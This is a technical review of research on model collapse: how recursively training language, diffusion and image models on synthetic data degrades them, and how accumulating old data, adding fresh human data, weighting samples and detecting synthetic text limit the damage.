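Every model got worse under replacement but not under accumulation. By round 10 of replacement, the small GPT-2's loss had reached 2.91, a rise in perplexity from about 6 to 18. The larger Llama 2 model was producing made-up words by round 8. As in the regression, training on a purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one slowed the damage but didn't prevent it.

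Of the experiments here, the low-temperature run comes closest to testing systematic error. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens when it generates text, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3. The loss then more than tripled by round 4 under replacement but stayed at 1.75 under accumulation. This is encouraging, but logarithmic growth in the error would be hard to see in four rounds.

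The regression theory predicts a small rise in error under accumulation, but the language models improved. Longer training is a likely reason, since one pass through the accumulated data in round 4 takes four times as many steps as one pass through the original stories. In the runs on a fifth of the data, three passes through the original stories in round 1 gave a loss of 1.99. A single pass through the accumulated set in round 4, which contained the same stories and three synthetic batches, gave 2.28. Repeating the original stories therefore helped more than adding three times as much synthetic text, and it took fewer steps.

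A second set of experiments used a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. The researchers trained it on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules and ran eight rounds. The test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation, but under replacement it jumped in the first synthetic round and then changed little, whereas the regression error had grown steadily. This suggests that most of the damage came from something other than gradual build-up of sampling error.

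The results for images were less favourable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it, on the CelebA collection of about 200,000 faces. These models generate new faces by decoding random codes. Under replacement, they ended up generating essentially one face. Accumulation slowed the decline considerably, but the test error still rose from round to round, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses and accessories. The models could still reconstruct glasses and hats from real photographs, so they had evidently kept the ability to represent these details but had stopped producing them from random codes.

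Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not establish why the error rises. A systematic error in the autoencoders, like the extra spread in kernel density estimation, would produce this pattern. They also mention an earlier image experiment by Martínez and colleagues, with a different design and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though data accumulated. Quality seems to have fallen only when each round added twice as many synthetic images as the pool already held. New images made up two thirds of the set in every round, so each round would have added two thirds of any systematic error instead of a shrinking fraction of it.

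Kazdan and colleagues extended the comparison to pretrained language models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, Nvidia's dataset for training assistants. Each round produced a synthetic dataset of the same size. For all three models, the loss on real test examples rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation, which agrees with the results from the much smaller TinyStories models.

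### Training on a fixed-size subset

Kazdan and colleagues tested their fixed-budget variant, which trains each model on a random subset of the accumulated pool, on bell curves, kernel density estimates, linear regression, TinyStories and the Gemma 2 fine-tuning. In all five settings, the test loss was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

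The regression argument helps explain the plateau. The pool behaves much as it does under accumulation. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of it than the last, so its average content stabilizes. But each model trains on only a limited sample from the pool, and the sampling error never shrinks. The sample also contains less and less human data.

Developers with limited computing budgets can avoid runaway error without training on all the data, but the pool they sample from still has to contain the old data, and the smaller training set leaves their loss permanently higher. Kazdan and colleagues also investigated whether the number of real examples or their share matters more, which a later section covers.

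### What the first sample settles

The limits in these theorems are multiples of the first model's error. In the worked regression, the error levels off at 0.164, and 0.1 of that comes from noise in the original 111 labels. Further rounds of synthetic data cannot remove this part, because the model that generates the new labels has no information about where the original ones were wrong. Keeping the original data holds later models close to the fit from the first sample, which may itself be inaccurate.

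The gap is easiest to see when the original dataset is too small to determine all the weights. Dohmatob and colleagues study a version of the regression with no noise and fewer examples than weights. If there are half as many examples as weights, the first model misses half of the squared length of the true weights on average, because the inputs do not cover the remaining directions. Relabelling the same inputs with this model reproduces the original labels exactly, so adding more copies does not recover the missing half.

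Accumulation also bounds the error for rare words in the previous section's model, which copies word frequencies from a corpus of a million words. A word that occurs once in the human text can never disappear from the training set. Its frequency can still drift, typically by about 80 percent of its starting value over an unlimited number of rounds, compared with 8 percent for a word that occurs a hundred times. A word that people use but that is missing from the original corpus never enters the training set.

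Synthetic data can still improve a model's score. In some of Kazdan and colleagues' kernel density experiments, adding it lowered the loss on real test data because the synthetic points filled gaps between the original ones. The synthetic points contained no new observations of the true distribution. They helped because the method assumes that distribution is smooth, which suited those datasets. If the assumption had been wrong, the points filling the gaps would have been inaccurate.

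Retention also preserves any bias in how the first sample was collected. If the original documents come mostly from one group of writers, or if the annotators misunderstood their instructions, the theorems guarantee that later models stay near the distribution those data represent. Correcting such a bias, or reducing the sampling error of the first round, requires new observations of the target. In the worked regression, if a developer started with 222 real examples and generated 222 synthetic ones per round, the error would level off at 0.078, below the smaller loop's error of 0.1 before it uses any synthetic data.

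## What fresh human data adds in each round

New human data can correct the error that the first sample leaves in every later model. Experiments before 2025 showed that adding such data helps. Theorems from 2026 show how much a developer needs in each round for simple models.

### The early loops

In 2024, Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops. In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first trained only on model output. In the fixed-data loop, every generation's training set included the same real data. In the fresh-data loop, each generation also received newly collected real data. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the final model in the fresh-data loop, but amounts above some threshold made it worse. The experiments did not provide a theory of where that threshold lies.

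In the same year, Bertrand and colleagues proved a theorem about a loop that trains each model on a fixed real dataset plus the newest model's output. Turgeman and Tirer's *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) describes the loop as stable if the first model is already close to the data distribution and real data make up a large enough part of the training set. The guarantee is local, so it doesn't apply if the first model is far from that distribution.

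Turgeman and Tirer dropped both conditions and added fresh data, but they studied a much simpler model, a bell curve in any number of dimensions.

### When the error disappears

Their loop resembles the situation of a developer who collects web pages without knowing who wrote them. It starts with a sample of real data, and every later round adds a batch of unlabeled items, each drawn from either the true distribution or the latest model. The developer keeps everything and fits the mean and covariance to the whole pool.

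Suppose the latest estimate of the mean is off by d. The real items in the new batch centre on the true mean, and the synthetic ones centre on the wrong one. If a share f of the batch is real, the batch is off by (1 − f) × d on average. If the batch makes up a share w of the enlarged pool, the next estimate is off by

(1 − w) × d + w × (1 − f) × d = (1 − f × w) × d

plus some new sampling error. A batch of 1,000 documents, half of them fresh human text, in a pool of 10,000 therefore removes 5 percent of the inherited error.

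Over many rounds, the first model's error shrinks by the product of all these factors, which approaches zero exactly when the sum of f × w over the rounds is infinite. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean, the covariance and the fitted distribution all converge to the truth if this sum is infinite, and that none of them does if it is finite. The new sampling errors don't prevent convergence, because their squares have a finite sum and later fresh data shrink them too.

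With batches of equal size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool. If a fixed share f of each batch is real, the fresh real data's shares of the pool over all rounds add up to f × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit however small f is. Even one real document in a thousand is therefore enough, given unlimited rounds. The batches can also differ in size, as long as the real share of each stays above some fixed minimum.

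The first model's deviation still fades to zero if the real share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. With a share of 1/ln t, the terms are 1/(t ln t), and their sum grows without limit, roughly like ln ln t. With a share of 1/√t, the terms are 1/t^1.5 and their sum is finite, so part of the deviation remains forever. If every batch is as large as the original dataset, that part is about 12 percent.

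The developer in the 1/√t case never stops collecting human data. After a million rounds of 1,000 documents each, the pool contains about two million fresh human documents. These would be enough for a very precise estimate on their own, but they are diluted by about a billion others. Convergence in the 1/ln t case is not much use in practice either, because halving the squared error that remains after a million rounds would take about 300 million rounds.

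The product f × w is the number of fresh real items in a round divided by the size of the whole pool. A steady supply of human text can therefore fail to remove the original error if the amount of synthetic text added each round keeps growing. Suppose people write 1,000 new documents in every round, while models add 1,000 synthetic documents in the first round and 1,000 more in each round than in the one before. The pool then grows like the square of the number of rounds, so the sum of f × w over all rounds is finite and some of the original error never goes away.

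When f is zero, there is no fresh data to move the estimate towards the truth. The squared error of the mean then stays between one and two times that of the first model, whatever the batch sizes. The 64 percent rise under plain accumulation occurs when every batch is the same size as the original dataset. The fitted curve also remains too narrow, because the expected covariance is smaller than the true covariance by exactly the covariance of the errors in the mean.

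### Why one half matters

Convergence can still be extremely slow. With a constant real share f and equal batches, the inherited error falls like t^(−f), so its square falls like t^(−2f), while the squared error of an estimate from purely real data falls like 1/t. Ordinary sampling error therefore determines the rate if f is above one half, and the inherited error determines it if f is below one half, because the slower-falling error eventually dominates.

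Writing a for the synthetic share of each new batch and N for the size of the pool, Turgeman and Tirer find that the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to

- 1/N when a is below 1/2
- ln N / N when a is exactly 1/2
- N^(−2(1 − a)) when a is above 1/2

If the synthetic share a of the documents added each round is below one half, synthetic data increase the error by a constant factor but don't change how fast it falls as the pool grows. If a is above one half, halving the error requires multiplying the pool by 2^(1/(2(1 − a))). The opening section's scheme, which adds 1,000 fresh and 1,000 synthetic documents per round, is exactly at the boundary between these two cases.

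The table applies their formula to large batches, each the size of the original dataset. It lists errors as multiples of the first model's squared error, and round 1 is the fit to the original data.

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 2 times |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.019 | 0.0020 | 2 times |
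| 50% | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.0079 | slightly over 2 times |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.088 | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 32 times |
| 99% | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.46 | about 10^15 times |
| 100% | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | impossible |

When 90 percent of the training data is synthetic, the model is still worse in round 10 than it was at the start, and after a thousand rounds its error has only fallen to half its original level. At 99 percent, the theorem still guarantees that the model converges, but no developer could collect enough data to observe this. Over any realistic number of rounds, the model would look much like one trained with no fresh data.

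The error never more than doubles, and whether it rises in the first round depends on the batch size and the synthetic share. When batches are the same size as the original dataset, the error rises if the synthetic share exceeds about 73 percent. This threshold is close to 50 percent for batches much smaller than the original dataset, because the first estimate is already accurate compared with what a mostly synthetic batch can add. The threshold approaches 100 percent for very large batches.

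### A test on photographs

Turgeman and Tirer also ran the loop with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The first model trained on 5,000 real images. Each of the next eight rounds added 5,000 more, of which 0, 25, 75 or 100 percent came from the latest model. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. FID compares bell curves fitted to features of the generated and real images, so it is close to the quantity in the theorem.

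The first model scored 33.8. By the ninth round, the score was 9.7 with only real images and 13.5 with 25 percent synthetic images. With no fresh images, the score had risen to 39.7, and the increases were getting smaller. These results fit the theory, including the roughly constant gap between the runs with 0 and 25 percent synthetic images.

The run with 75 percent synthetic images fits the theory less well. The theory predicts a continuing decline in its score, but the score fell to 27.0 by the third round and was still above 27 in the ninth. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that the simple training strategy or the small model may be responsible. The stall also coincides with a change they made only in this run. From the fourth round on, they continued training the previous model at a lower learning rate instead of starting afresh. Each condition had only one run.

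A systematic error could also cause a stall. The bell-curve theory includes only sampling error, but suppose each model's output is shifted by the same amount, b, relative to the data it learned from. Fresh data pull the pool back towards the truth while each synthetic batch pushes it away, and the two balance when the pool is off by

b × a / (1 − a)

The pool settles at a third of the shift when the synthetic share is 25 percent, and at three times the shift when it is 75 percent. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a problem with the training recipe, but diffusion models do have at least one error that has the same direction in every round.

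### Fresh data in diffusion models

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses a loop in which each diffusion model trains on a mixture of fresh data and output from the previous model. The samples are not labelled as fresh or generated, and training sets from earlier rounds are not reused.

The chi-squared divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It takes the ratio of the model's density to the true density at each point, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the true distribution. Mixing in a share f of fresh data multiplies each ratio's distance from 1 by 1 − f, and so multiplies the divergence by (1 − f)². An error from m rounds ago therefore counts only (1 − f)^(2m) as much as a new one. After ten rounds, an error counts for 12 percent of its original size if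 10 percent of the data is fresh, and about a millionth if 50 percent is.

The formula holds only up to constant factors and an added bias term. It also assumes that the learning errors are small in every round and add up to a finite total over infinitely many rounds, so each model must eventually learn its training data almost perfectly. If the errors instead stay above some minimum and remain visible in the generated data, the divergence does not go to zero. Khelifa and colleagues add that the number of samples needed to keep these errors small may grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

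In one simulation, the target was five clusters in ten dimensions. After 20 generations with 10 percent fresh data, the generated points had spread far beyond the clusters. With 50 percent, the clusters were blurred but recognisable, and with 90 percent they were stable. A test on Fashion-MNIST images showed a similar pattern.

In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) also found an error that would remain even with perfect learning. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. Developers stop this process slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, so every generated item keeps a little noise. The next model learns that noise along with the data, then adds more when it generates data.

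If a share f of each round's training data is fresh and blurring is the only error, the loop provably converges to a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the true distribution. A share f of the mixture has been blurred once, f(1 − f) twice, f(1 − f)² three times, and so on. The average is 1/f rounds of blurring, or ten rounds with 10 percent fresh data and two rounds with 50 percent.

The earlier example with peaks at −3 and +3 shows the effect on rare or separate groups. At a stopping time of 0.5, which Khelifa and colleagues use in a simulation, the two peaks merge after five rounds of blurring. Data blurred five or more times make up 66 percent of the final mixture when 10 percent of each training set is fresh, but 6 percent when half is fresh. Finer features of the distribution fade faster than its mean and overall spread.

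If the stopping time stays fixed, any fresh share below 100 percent leaves some accumulated blur. Other persistent errors can also build up, to at most 1/f times their size in a single round, where f is the fresh share. More fresh data reduces the build-up, but developers can remove it only by fixing the source of the error. For blur, that means stopping later in each successive round, which in the ideal case brings the model back to the true distribution. In practice, the instability that led developers to stop early limits how quickly they can move the stopping time.

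Khelifa and colleagues ran eight generations on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 90 percent fresh data. The images lost the most fine detail when the share of fresh data was small, and the loss grew over the generations. Early stopping did not cause the loss, because it leaves noise that adds fine-grained variation to an image. The researchers attribute the loss to smoothing by the trained network, so in this test an ordinary learning error affected fine detail more than the early-stopping error they had isolated.

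### Weighting the two kinds of data

Developers who know which items are synthetic can give them a different weight from real ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* works out the best weights for a developer who can't keep old data, perhaps because a privacy law limits how long a company may store personal information. Each round then uses only n fresh real samples and m samples from the previous model.

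The next estimate of the mean is w times the average of the fresh samples plus 1 − w times the average of the synthetic ones. With k = n/m, the squared error after many rounds is

(w² + (1 − w)² × k) / (2w − w²)

times the error from one fresh batch alone. The weight that minimises it is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

At this weight, the remaining error is also w times the error from using the fresh batch alone. For equal numbers of real and synthetic samples, k is 1 and the best weight is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

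| Synthetic samples per fresh sample | Best weight on the fresh batch | Error with the best weight | Error with all samples treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.502 |

The table shows errors as multiples of the error from using only the fresh batch, and all are below 1, so synthetic data help in every row. This is because the previous model retains some information about real data that the developer has since deleted. Each model passes on part of what it learned from its fresh batch, so the result resembles an average over all the real data ever collected, with older batches counting less.

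With equal numbers of fresh and synthetic samples, the golden ratio is the best weighting, but pooling the samples without weights gives an error only 8 percent higher. Weighting matters more when synthetic data dominate, because the error from unweighted pooling never falls below half the error from fresh data alone, while the weighted error can fall much further.

The result is exact for the mean of a bell curve. For the covariance and for a wider family that includes linear and logistic regression, it holds when the samples are large. It also assumes the weight is the same in every round. With a fixed weight, the error never goes to zero, however many rounds of fresh data there are. If the developer instead chooses the weight according to the total number of rounds, T, and generates enough synthetic data, the error can fall like (log T)/T, which is nearly as good as the 1/T that comes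 from keeping every real sample.

Giving the fresh data too little weight can make the error of the covariance grow without limit, a failure that does not show up in the error of the mean. With 100 synthetic samples per round, this happens if the fresh batch has a weight below about 1 percent.

Synthetic samples don help a developer estimate a bell curve if all the real data can be kept and identified, although they can help other methods, as in the kernel density experiments. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur studied the best ratios of real to synthetic data for regressions with more weights than examples. Like the weighting scheme above, such results are hard to apply to web text, which rarely has reliable labels for what is real and what is synthetic.

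### What detecting synthetic text is worth

Turgeman and Tirer measure the value of a perfect detector by comparing the number of real samples in the pool with the number of real samples that alone would give an estimate as accurate as the unlabelled pool does. In the table of error rates above, a synthetic share of 25 percent leaves about 750 batches' worth of real data in the pool by round 1,000, and the pooled estimate is as accurate as one from 508 batches of real data alone. A perfect detector would increase the effective sample size by about half. At a synthetic share of 90 percent, the pool contains about 101 batches' worth of real data, but the pooled estimate is only as accurate as one from two batches, so a perfect detector would increase the effective sample size by a factor of 50.

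As the developer collects more data, this factor stays bounded if synthetic items are a minority of each new batch but grows without limit if they are a majority. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, which started from only 20 real samples, the factor reached about 1,000 with a pool of a million items and a synthetic share between 90 and 95 percent. It falls as the synthetic share approaches 100 percent, because little real data is left to find.

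The results for photographs follow the same pattern. Removing all the synthetic images from the final training set would have improved the FID from 13.5 to about 10.3 in the run with 25 percent synthetic images. In the run with 75 percent, it would have improved the FID from above 27 to about 13.8, even though the training set would have shrunk from 45,000 images to 15,000.

An imperfect detector can also be useful, because it lowers the synthetic share of the data kept. Suppose 90 percent of each new batch is synthetic, and a detector removes 79 percent of the synthetic documents and 5 percent of the human ones, chosen at random within each kind. The remaining batch is about 67 percent synthetic. In the bell-curve theory, halving the error would take 2.8 times as much data with the filter, compared with 32 times as much without it. The detector would have to remove just over 89 percent of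 the synthetic documents to bring their share below one half.

Real detectors make systematic mistakes. They are more likely to miss synthetic text that resembles human writing, and they may wrongly remove unusually repetitive human writing. If they removed the same kinds of human text in every round, they would create a systematic error that fresh data cannot correct.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos reported in 2025 that detecting machine-generated text can prevent language model collapse. Turgeman and Tirer cite their work as evidence that detection helps, but describe reliable detection as an unsolved problem. *SynthSentry* scores whole collections of documents to make detection easier, since mistakes about single documents can average out. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequencies of short word sequences fall off, and how much the predictability scores from three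 small language models differ for each document. The final score is the collection's distance from a reference sample of text written before generative models were common.

To test the score on unfamiliar generators, the researchers left related models out of the scoring panel. The score then ranked a random synthetic document above a random human one between 82 and 96 percent of the time. If the scores of both kinds followed bell curves of equal width, the best result would match the detector above, which catches 79 percent of synthetic documents while wrongly flagging 5 percent of human ones. But each test used only 12 human and 12 synthetic documents, and the largest generator had 135 million parameters, far fewer than the models that write most synthetic text. The researchers did not run the planned comparison with existing detectors or test the score on text from several generations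 of recursive training.

The false alarm rate depended heavily on how the researchers set the threshold. A threshold based on 15 reference documents flagged 21 percent of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, against a target of 5 percent. With a separate pool of 100 documents, the rate fell to between 4 and 7 percent in every domain. Most of the "clean" documents came from templates, so the rates for real contracts or medical notes could differ.

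Screening also takes a lot of computing time. On a single processor core, without optimisation, the three language models would need between 155 and 294 days to score a billion tokens. Using them only on borderline cases cut the computing time by 62 percent.

*SynthSentry* also tests, on a small scale, whether removing suspicious text improves a model. The researchers hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70 percent synthetic, removed the text that scored as most suspicious, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. The model learned at least seven of the eight facts even with nothing removed, so the filter had almost no damage to repair. When they removed 75 percent of the collection, the filter began to delete the documents that contained the facts, and the model's recall fell to six facts in one version of the test and five in the other.

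## Whether any synthetic share does harm

The theorems so far allow a great deal of synthetic data, as long as human data stays in the training set or keeps arriving. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It claims, with a supporting theorem, that even 1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, however large the training set becomes. Whether this conflicts with the earlier results depends on the theorem's assumptions.

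### A floor under the error

The setting is again linear regression, with n training examples, of which a share a is synthetic. Real and synthetic inputs come from the same distribution, but real labels use the true weights plus noise, while synthetic labels use a different set of weights plus noise. The gap between the two labeling rules, c², is the average squared difference between their noise-free labels for the same input. The developer fits one model to all n examples and tests it on the real rule.

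When examples far outnumber weights, the fitted weights lie between the two sets. If 10 percent of the data is synthetic, they lie a tenth of the way from the true weights to the synthetic ones. With d weights and noise variance s², this gives

test error ≈ s²d / n + a² × c²

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second term doesn't contain n, so it sets a floor. Adding real data as the dataset grows can't remove this floor, because the developer keeps adding synthetic data at the same rate.

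The worked regression from earlier gives a sense of scale. It had 10 weights, a noise variance of 1 and a first model with a test error of 0.1. If that first model labels all the synthetic examples, c² is 0.1, and the theorem gives these test errors:

| Synthetic share | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1 million examples | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
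| 10% | 0.0112 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.0354 | 0.0260 | 0.0250 | 0.025 |

The claim about 1 percent is correct in the limit, but in this example the damage is not noticeable until the training set approaches a million examples. A synthetic share of 50 percent does severe damage. Someone with half a million real examples and half a million synthetic ones could cut the error by a factor of more than a thousand by discarding the synthetic half.

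The theorem counts data as synthetic if its distribution differs from the test distribution. Labels from human annotators who misunderstood their instructions would produce the same floor, and data from a perfect generator would produce no floor. The conclusion therefore assumes that the gap between the two distributions stays the same as the dataset grows. For that to hold, a developer with a million examples would have to keep using labels from a model trained on 111.

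Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse retraining the generator, with the latest model in each round labelling the synthetic part of the next training set. The error then settles near s²d/n divided by 1 − a², which is a third above s²d/n when half the data is synthetic, and more data again lowers the error. In their experiment, five such rounds restored the normal rate of improvement, but training on the real half alone gave a lower error still. They consider the method impractical because it needs plenty of real data, several rounds of training and a reliable way to tell real examples from synthetic ones. A developer who can tell them apart could also give the synthetic ones less weight. In a test with 10,000 real examples and 100 weights, the best weight for the synthetic data was about zero.

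### Neural networks and model size

The evidence from neural networks is less conclusive than the theorem. For small networks that classified handwritten digits, Dohmatob and colleagues found that a larger synthetic share slowed the gains from more data and eventually stopped them. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on mixtures of synthetic stories and BabiStories, which the language model Mixtral wrote in imitation of TinyStories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed GPT-2's improvement but did not stop it, though the researchers expected a plateau with more data.

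They also asked whether larger models cope better. To keep the mathematics tractable, they represented a network by a fixed random layer followed by a trained one, and used the width of the random layer as the model's size. With 500 training examples, the widest models did best when the synthetic labels were good, but an intermediate width did better when the labels were poor. The error rises sharply where the width equals the number of examples. Beyond that point, the theory predicts that larger models can become more robust again, though not immune.

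Results from GPT-2 models of 12, 18 and 24 layers, all trained only on synthetic stories, partly matched this. The deeper models had lower loss than the shallower ones below about 10 billion training tokens and higher loss above 30 billion. But the synthetic collection had roughly 22 million short stories, so by 30 billion tokens the models had probably trained on each story several times. Ordinary overfitting could explain part of the reversal.

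### Missing data and wrong data

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, makes an argument about synthetic data that is correct but incomplete. It studies a model that memorises the answers to questions. Some questions are common and many are rare, with the i-th most common having a probability proportional to 1/i^β. The model answers correctly only if the question was in its training data. With β = 1.5, its error falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

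Suppose the generator produces only the 1,000 most common questions. The rest make up 2.4 percent of what real users ask, so the error can't fall below 2.4 percent however many synthetic examples the developer collects. The gains start to run out at around 32,000 examples. A cut-off like this can come from sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens, or from the generator's limited training set. In the second case, the new model's error levels off near the generator's, and each further generation adds about the same amount of error again.

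Here even a small fixed share of real data restores progress. With 2 percent real data, the error plateaus until about 1.6 million examples, then falls at its normal rate, as if the set contained only the real examples. Human data that targets the missing questions also works, but it has to begin close to where the generator's coverage ends. If a developer buys only questions rarer than the 2,000th most common, those between the 1,000th and the 2,000th are still missing, and the plateau remains.

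The two theorems give different results for mixing because they assume different faults in the synthetic data. In the memorising model, the synthetic data omits some questions but every answer is right, so one real example of a missing question fills that gap completely. In the regression, the synthetic labels are wrong, and the model averages them with the real ones. Synthetic text can have both faults, since a generator can omit rare continuations and give common ones the wrong probabilities. *A Tale of Tails* acknowledges that its result about mixing cannot fully hold for text, because a model that learns the mixed distribution will always differ somewhat from the real distribution.

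Its experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 nonetheless showed some recovery. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia, had it rewrite the last quarter of each, and trained the next model on the result. The first generation of synthetic text was less useful than the original, and the second was much less useful. Mixing in 2 percent of the original text in every round greatly reduced the damage, and the loss flattened for a while before falling again. Part of the damage came from the sampling settings, which favoured likely tokens.

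### Bounded error without improvement

Schaeffer and colleagues replied to *Strong Model Collapse* in their position paper of March 2025. For training on web text, they consider it realistic to assume that computing power and datasets grow, filtering improves, synthetic data accumulates beside real data, and the real share falls. In their view, the most catastrophic forecasts depend on deleting all earlier data in every round, which no leading developer does. They also cite the accumulation theorems, under which the error stays bounded even as the real share goes to zero.

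The objection about deletion applies to the tests of model size that used only synthetic stories, but not to the theorem in *Strong Model Collapse*, which assumes a fixed share of real data in the training set. The accumulation theorems don't refute that theorem either, because they describe how error changes from one generation to the next, not how it changes as the dataset grows. Error can stay bounded over generations and still stop falling as data is added. In the worked regression, the training set has 11,100 examples after 100 rounds of accumulation and the test error is 0.163, whereas the same number of real examples would give 0.0009. The loop has therefore collapsed if collapse means losing the gains from more data, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

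The two sides disagree about how the gap will change. Schaeffer and colleagues expect synthetic text to improve as models and filters improve, which would lower the floor. The convergence result for fresh data also relies on a generator that improves as the pool grows. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the gap fixed, which would be reasonable if old model output stays on the web or if text from newer models keeps sharing a pattern that human text lacks. Neither paper can settle the question, because neither measures how the gap in web text has changed over time.

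Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate that, given how much text exists, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That estimate covers only the slow loss of variety through sampling error, not a floor caused by wrong labels or the early loss of rare items. In their position paper, they accept that models will lose some of the tail of real data and that scaling laws may change. They mainly dispute the popular belief that synthetic text will make future models useless.

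### The number of human examples and their share

Adding synthetic data to a fixed human dataset lowers the human share but not the number of human examples. Kazdan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the share from that of the number. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on HelpSteer2, generated 100,000 answers, and kept the 55,000 that had at most 512 tokens. They then trained new models on mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones. Losses on real test data ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4, or perplexities of about 3 to 4.

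The number of real examples on its own explained 59 percent of the variation in the loss, and the share of real data explained 34 percent. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic data lowered the loss, and the best amount of synthetic data was also around 1,024 examples. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss. In some cases, removing all the synthetic data lowered the loss more than doubling the real data did.

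The regression formula produces the same pattern. Suppose a developer adds nine synthetic examples for every human one, again with a gap of 0.1. With 100 human examples, the error falls from 0.11 to 0.09, because the noise in such a small sample caused more error than the synthetic labels do. With 10,000 human examples, it rises from 0.001 to 0.08.

The benefit of adding synthetic data to a very small set of human examples may be hard to reproduce. Kazdan and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned their generator on the full HelpSteer2 dataset, so its answers could contain information from thousands of human examples that the smallest mixtures lacked. A developer who has only 128 human examples cannot train such a generator on them, though a strong model trained elsewhere might serve the same purpose.

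### Replacing all but the last tenth

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the size of the training set constant and replaced human examples with synthetic ones. They used four datasets for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about one. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic examples from the same source texts, with three human examples in each prompt as a guide, and Llama 3.1 8B learned from the mixtures. The table gives the question-answering results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording of an answer matches a human reference:

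| Dataset | 0% synthetic | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 38.7 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

On the first three datasets, about nine tenths of the total loss came from replacing the last tenth of the human data. On ROPES, the score was highest at 90 percent synthetic, then fell 9 points at 100 percent. In the regression, where the floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, the last tenth would account for only 19 percent of the damage. The curve looks more like the one in *A Tale of Tails*, where a few real examples supply something that is missing from the synthetic data.

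Ashok and May then looked more closely at training sets of 5,000 examples. Replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones raised the score in all twelve question-answering runs, by between 2 and 27 points. But the scores were noisy. In one CoQA run, the score was 42.8 with 125 human examples and only 25.3 with 250. The general pattern also appeared when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic data rather than GPT-3.5, but all three are now old models. With only 1,000 training examples, the results were less consistent.

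Ashok and May added 200 human examples to synthetic training sets and calculated how many more synthetic examples would give the same gain. The median was about 16,900 for WANLI, one of the claim-checking datasets, 6,000 for ROPES and 36,900 for FairyTaleQA. It was only 237 for FEVER, where extra data of either kind soon stopped helping. On WANLI, human examples would therefore be cheaper if each cost less than about 85 synthetic ones. These estimates depend on extending a fitted curve, and Ashok and May say not to take the average for FairyTaleQA, 282,000, literally. The "human" examples in WANLI were also partly synthetic, since GPT-3 drafted them and crowd workers revised and labelled them.

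The human examples may have helped so much because they came from the same dataset as the test. When Ashok and May trained claim-checking models on two datasets and tested them on a third, accuracy fell steadily as synthetic data replaced human data, with no sudden drop when the last human examples were removed. On FEVER it fell from 83.0 to 78.9 percent as the synthetic share rose to three quarters, and then to 76.0 percent when all the data was synthetic. A few human examples can show a model how the questions and answers in one dataset usually look, but that doesn't help much on a different dataset.

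### Proposed limits on the synthetic share

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* that models can safely train on up to 20 percent synthetic data. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, with synthetic shares from 0 to 50 percent and no filtering. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 24.1 percent without synthetic data to 22.8 percent at a 20 percent share, 19.3 percent at 30 percent and 14.2 percent at 50 percent. Reading comprehension fell less, from 68.2 without synthetic data to 60.3 at a 50 percent share.

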